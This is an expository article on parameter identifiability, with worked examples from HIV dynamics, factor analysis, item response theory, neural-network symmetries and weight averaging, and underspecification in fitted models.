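Any of these parameter values can be used to forecast this patient's viral load, because they all give the same curve. *Threshold Geometry, Bifurcation, and Data-Driven Analysis of a Vaccination-Treatment Model* (2026) reports a similar pattern for hepatitis B, where the data constrain the model's outputs tightly but several individual parameters only weakly. A forecast can still be wrong after an intervention, such as a drug that doubles c, because the two orderings of c and δ then predict different viral loads.

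A biologist who wants to know how fast an infected cell releases virus cannot learn that rate, p, from this fit. Comparing p between two patients is no more reliable, because each fit may have a different scale. The same is true of comparing neuron 17 in two networks. For an auditor who has a single network's weights on file, non-identifiability matters only for claims about what the training data taught the network.

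### Five tests

The most decisive test is a proof, and for models like this one, software can do the algebra. It differentiates the equation for the measured quantity until it can eliminate the quantities that nobody measured. Eliminating I gives

V″ + (c + δ)V′ + cδV = pβTV

where c and δ appear only through their sum and product. Eliminating T as well shows that the data determine d, β, c + δ, cδ and ps. Every other identified quantity is a function of these five.

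This test assumes perfect measurements and a correct model, so passing it does not mean that real data will be enough to determine the parameter. The software may also check a slightly different property from the one the user has in mind. In one of Alsammani's examples, an experimenter measures a constant x and the quantity θx + θ². If x = 1, the second measurement is 6 for both θ = 2 and θ = −3. The software still reports that θ is globally identifiable, but warns that this may require several experiments. A second experiment with x = 2 would distinguish the two values, which then give 8 and 3.

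The identifiability result also holds only for almost all parameter values. *Differentiable Causal Discovery for Singular Linear Models under Confounding* (Zhou, Ng and Zhang, 2026) gives an example with five variables, some of which share hidden causes. When one coefficient is −½ instead of ½, deleting a hidden cause from the true model leaves the distribution unchanged. In simulations with 1,000 observations, the smaller model then had the better average BIC, 16,023.6 against 16,029.3 (lower is better), and the two models almost tied on WBIC. Both models give the same distribution, so these data contain no evidence for the hidden cause, whichever score is used, though the paper counts the BIC result as a failure of BIC.

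A quicker check is whether the Fisher matrix has full rank at the fitted parameter. In the HIV model, this detects the rescaling of T, I, s and p, provided the unknown starting values count as parameters. It misses the swap of c and δ because it only detects equivalent parameters close to the fitted one, and the two versions lie far apart. The matrix can also lack full rank where the parameter is identifiable, as it did for the model with mean θ² at θ = 0.

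*Parameter Identifiability beyond the Fisher Information Approximation in Data-Driven Modeling* (Wang and Hao, 2026) shows how second derivatives can constrain a parameter along a flat direction of a singular Fisher matrix. If they do, and the model fits the data exactly, an error of size ε in the data can move the parameter by about √ε, which is much larger than ε but still shrinks to zero as ε does. If the fit is not exact, the misfit can also contribute curvature. In an HIV example, the estimate of a parameter's uncertainty was wrong by more than a factor of ten when this curvature was left out.

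To compute a profile likelihood, the analyst fixes one parameter at a series of values, refits all the others each time, and plots the best log-likelihood. In a regular model, the values whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the peak form an approximate 95% interval. Refitting is essential because other parameters may compensate for the change. In the regression with the duplicated column, changing β₁ from 3 to 100 ruins the fit if β₂ stays at 0, but refitting β₂ to −97 restores it. The profile is therefore flat, while a plot without refitting would show a sharp but meaningless peak.

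Refitting takes a lot of computation. *Parameter identifiability and uncertainty quantification in a delayed within-host HIV dynamical model* profiles only two of its seven parameters, refitting the other six at every step. The threshold of 1.92 comes from the theory of regular models, which fails near singular parameters. Some researchers choose a cut-off by hand instead. The hepatitis B study accepted any value whose misfit was at most ten times the minimum, so its ranges are not 95% intervals.

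Researchers can also simulate data from known parameter values and check whether fitting recovers them, as *Identifiability, Sensitivity, and Genetic Algorithms in Bacterial Biofilm Selection Models* (2025) does. This can catch programming errors as well as weak data, but fitting may recover the values by luck. With the duplicated column, where the two coefficients sum to 3, software that picks the smallest coefficients always returns (1.5, 1.5). It would recover the true values perfectly if the data were simulated from (1.5, 1.5), but not if they were simulated from (3, 0). It is safer to simulate from many different values and to start each fit far from the true ones.

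The simplest test is to refit the same data from several random starts. If equally good fits give different values, the data don't determine the parameter. Agreement between fits is much weaker evidence that they do, because every run may share the same bias. The smallest-coefficients program, for example, would return 1.5 every time. Loman and Baker (2025), in *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations*, give the same warning about their own refits. They usually kept 100 to 200 runs per model and discarded any that fitted worse than the true parameters, to avoid mistaking a failed optimisation for ambiguity. With real data the true parameters are unknown, so the cut-off has to be based on the best fit found.

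### Remedies and their price

A little outside knowledge can sometimes remove an ambiguity. Alsammani cites earlier estimates that an HIV particle lasts about 0.3 days in the blood and a productively infected cell about 2.2 days, which correspond to loss rates of about 3.3 and 0.45 per day. Viral load measurements could at best determine these two values, but not which belongs to the virus and which to the infected cells. Knowing that the virus disappears faster settles this, but the answer is then only as reliable as that outside evidence.

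New kinds of data help only if they resolve the specific ambiguity. If the doctors also count healthy cells, this fixes the scale, so s and p become identifiable separately, but c and δ can still be swapped. Similarly, in the same tutorial's cholera model, reports of new cases are not enough to separate the rate at which people recover from the rate at which the bacteria die off in water. Testing the water shows how fast patients shed bacteria but doesn't separate these two rates, whereas counting the people who are currently ill does. *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (2025) takes a more systematic approach and designs experiments to make the profile-likelihood intervals as narrow as possible.

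An informative prior requires no new data and always gives a finite credible interval, but along a fibre this interval just repeats the prior. It therefore helps to report both the prior and posterior intervals. Wang and Hao's Bayesian definition of identifiability compares the two.

Another option is to remove parameters from the model. Choosing units for the cells so that p = 1 loses no information that viral load measurements could have provided, because only the product ps affected the curve. Deleting a real mechanism to make the remaining parameters identifiable is riskier, since their estimates may then include its effect, just as the estimated effect of the number of fire crews included the effect of fire size. The safest course is to report only identified quantities such as c + δ and ps, though these may not answer the biologist's question.

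### Factor analysis

Some parameters acquire a meaning only through a convention. In factor analysis, a psychologist explains people's scores on several tests by a few hidden factors. Each score is a weighted sum of the factors plus noise, and the weights are called loadings. If the factors are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the covariance between two tests is the sum of the products of their loadings. Suppose that three verbal and three mathematical tests have the loadings in the first two columns:

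| | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Rotated factor 1 | Rotated factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal tests | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Mathematical tests | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.71 | −0.42 |

The covariance between two verbal tests is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 in the first version and 0.50 + 0.18 = 0.68 in the second. The covariance between a verbal and a mathematical test is 0.32 in both. A psychologist would probably call the original factors verbal and mathematical ability, and the rotated ones general ability and a leaning towards words over numbers. The psychologist cannot use scores on these six tests to choose between the two accounts, because rotating the factors by any angle leaves every covariance unchanged.

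Software often rotates the factors until each loading is either large or close to zero, which gives the first version here. This makes the loadings easier to read, but it is not evidence that the mind contains two separate abilities. Some claims about loadings can still be tested. If the verbal tests depended only on one factor and the mathematical tests only on another, uncorrelated factor, the covariance between the two kinds of test would be 0 instead of 0.32.

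The number of factors is also a question for the data, and here singular learning theory makes a practical difference. For p tests, k fitted factors and r true ones, *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* gives the learning coefficient at a typical covariance matrix as

λ = (p(k + 2) + r(p − k + 1))/4

With six tests and two fitted factors, the model has 12 loadings and 6 noise variances. Rotation removes one of these 18 dimensions, leaving 17. If there are two factors, λ is half of 17, or 8.5. If there is only one, λ is 7.25, compared with 6 for the correct one-factor model. The unnecessary factor therefore raises the free energy by about 1.25 log n, and BIC's penalty is twice that. With 1,000 people, the two penalties are 8.6 and 17.3, so BIC rejects a weak second factor too readily.

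### Exam scores

Item response theory, which many exam boards use, estimates the ability of each person and the difficulty of each question together. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is

1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker students. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes nothing, so Suzuki, Ikejiri and Kurumadani (2026), in *Watanabe's Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory*, fix the first person's ability at zero. Doubling every a while halving every θ and b also changes nothing. It is therefore meaningless to say that one student is twice as able as another, but the ratio between two gaps in ability is an identified quantity. If discriminations can be negative, even the order of the students is a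 convention, because reversing the sign of every parameter leaves the probabilities the same.

Suzuki and colleagues prove that rescaling is the only remaining local ambiguity if every question discriminates and the students are not all equally able. With 20 questions and 100 students, the model has 139 free parameters. Rescaling accounts for one of them, so λ is half of the remaining 138, or 69. If five of the questions don't discriminate, every student has an even chance of answering those questions correctly, and the questions' difficulties can take any value. This lowers λ to 66.5.

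If every answer is a coin toss, λ falls to 10. One of the best parameters then has every ability, difficulty and discrimination at zero, and every entry of the Fisher matrix there is zero. The data still constrain the products a(θ − b) near that point, although the rank test would suggest that they constrain nothing.

These coefficients apply when the same 100 students take the same exam many times, with independent answers each time. Suzuki and colleagues note that the coefficients don't cover the usual case, in which the number of students grows.

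### Comparing the raw weights of networks

Neural networks have similar problems of scale, so the size of a weight is a poor guide to its importance. Batch normalisation standardises each neuron's input over a batch of examples. As *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* explains, multiplying all of a neuron's incoming weights by the same positive number then doesn't change the network's output, even without a compensating change elsewhere. Judging a weight's importance by how much the loss rises when one deletes it avoids this problem, because rescaling doesn't change the rise.

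Many researchers have thought that a network generalises better if its loss is flat around the trained weights, and they often measure flatness by the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each weight. Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017 that rescaling a network's weights can change such measures without changing the function it computes. Suppose that the network a·relu(bx) has to compute 6·relu(x), with inputs scaled so that its excess loss is ½(ab − 6)². At a perfect fit, the sum is a² + b², which is about 12 if both weights are 2.45, 37 if they are 6 and 1, and 360,000 if they are 0.01 and 600.

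Such rescaling can make this sum arbitrarily large, but for this network the sum never falls below 12. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) states that rescaling can also make the sum arbitrarily small, which is wrong for this network. Taking the smallest value over all rescaled copies is one way to get a well-defined measure.

*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) uses the same repair for the last layer of a classifier, where only the differences between the classes' weights matter. Adding the same vector to every class's weights can make a proxy for flatness grow without limit, so the paper takes the minimum over all such additions. Setting one class's weights to zero would also give a single value, but that value could depend on the class chosen.

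Flatness measures that are unaffected by rescaling test the hypothesis more fairly. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) uses two such measures, and cites an earlier finding that one of them, relative flatness, is among the measures most strongly correlated with good generalisation. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) defines flatness after removing the symmetries and proves some links to generalisation. The 2017 objection therefore applies to particular measures of flatness, and the hypothesis remains open.

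Averaging the weights of two networks can fail even if they compute the same function. Take the earlier network 3·tanh(2x + 1) − 5·tanh(4x) and a copy with its two neurons in the opposite order. Averaging the two lists of weights gives −2·tanh(3x + 0.5). At x = 0, both originals output about 2.3, but the averaged network outputs about −0.9.

Researchers measure this damage by the loss barrier. *BUMP* (2026) defines it as the highest loss on the straight line between two networks' weights, minus the two networks' average loss. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that the barrier between wide, separately trained networks would almost vanish after reordering the neurons of one network to match the other. In 2023, Ainsworth and colleagues confirmed this for several image classifiers, but ResNet-20 had to be 32 times its usual width. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*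 (2025) notes that matching works better in wider ResNets and worse in deeper ones, and extends the method to models with many interchangeable subnetworks.

Reordering is not enough for transformers, so Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, also rotate the activations that pass between layers. To match attention heads, they compare the product of the query and key matrices, which stays the same when an invertible matrix and its inverse are inserted between them. Using these extra symmetries, they found low or zero barriers between separately trained vision transformers and between separately trained GPT-2 models.

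Two networks may not have matching neurons even if their average works. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged very wide image classifiers without matching any neurons. For ResNet-20 at 32 times its usual width, the average was about 2.7 percentage points less accurate than the originals, compared with 5.1 points after matching. They merged only three pairs, so the difference may be due to chance. Shuffling the neurons at random before averaging also did little harm.

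According to Ito and colleagues, the averaged network behaves almost as if it ran both original networks side by side and added their outputs. Each layer halves the signal, so the predictions keep their order but become less confident, and a single rescaling of the final scores corrects this. Their experiments on small image datasets show that averaging can succeed even when weights in the same position are unrelated.

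### A neural network inside a scientific model

Scientists increasingly use a neural network for one unknown part of a model and keep physical parameters for the rest. Nobody needs that network's weights to be identifiable, but the physical parameters should be. Loman and Baker begin with a protein X that promotes its own production and decays at rate d:

X′ = U(X) − dX

where U is a small network that learns the production rate. If the true decay rate is 1, the network can learn U(X) + X instead of U(X), and a decay rate of 2 will then fit equally well. Only the difference U(X) − dX is identified. In their simulations, the profile likelihood for d was narrow when production followed a known type of formula, and broad when a network replaced it. The profile did drop at high values of d, but probably only because the network was too small to represent such steep functions. Somebody who took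 this drop for an upper limit on the decay rate would have measured the size of the network.

Constraints on U can make the decay rate d identifiable. If production must level off at high concentrations, adding a multiple of X to U would violate the constraint, so d is identifiable. If production must not fall as X rises, the data rule out decay rates below the true one but not those above it. In practice, such constraints help only over the range of concentrations that the data cover.

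In a chain of four proteins where only the last was measured, a network that had to decrease between known limits gave a better estimate of the decay rate than the correct formula with unknown parameters. However, Loman and Baker gave the network the exact limits, which a biologist would rarely know.

Replacing a wrong assumption with a flexible network can also reduce the bias in a physical parameter's estimate. Loman and Baker simulated an epidemic in which infections did not rise in proportion to the number of infected people, then fitted a standard model that assumed they did. The model matched the case numbers, but its profile for the recovery rate was narrow and peaked at the wrong value. When they replaced the assumption with a network, the profile was consistent with the true rate and barely wider than with the correct formula. The standard model's bias was small in this example,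 and a network does not always help. In a model of an insect population, using a network made both the parameter estimates and the predictions much worse. All of these tests used simulated data and networks with at most 12 hidden neurons.

### Models that agree only on the test data

When parameters are exactly non-identifiable, different values give the same outputs on every possible input. A more common problem is underspecification, where models do equally well on the test data but differ elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) brought the problem to wide attention in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained the same networks repeatedly, changing only the random seed. The resulting networks did about equally well on ordinary test data but differed on stress tests, such as corrupted photographs or medical images from a type of camera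 absent from the training data.

A model can predict the early growth of an epidemic accurately with the wrong infection and recovery rates. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a rate equal to the infection rate minus the recovery rate, so rates of 0.3 and 0.1 per day give the same early growth as rates of 0.7 and 0.5. In the standard SIR model, the first epidemic eventually infects 94% of the population and the second only 51%. Both rates can be identified from the whole course of the epidemic, but a test set drawn from its first few weeks would not distinguish one pair of rates from the other.

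Later work has found the same pattern in other settings, including the networks that Lehman and Stanley trained to compute |x|. Loman and Baker fitted a model of two interacting proteins to measurements of only one. The fits matched the measurements closely, but their predictions for the other protein were inaccurate and varied widely.

More test data on the first protein would not have exposed the errors in the predictions for the second, because the fits already agreed on the first. But unlike exact non-identifiability, underspecification goes away with the right data. When Loman and Baker fitted measurements of both proteins, the predictions became accurate and the range of estimates for the decay rate became much narrower, even though the measurements were noisier.
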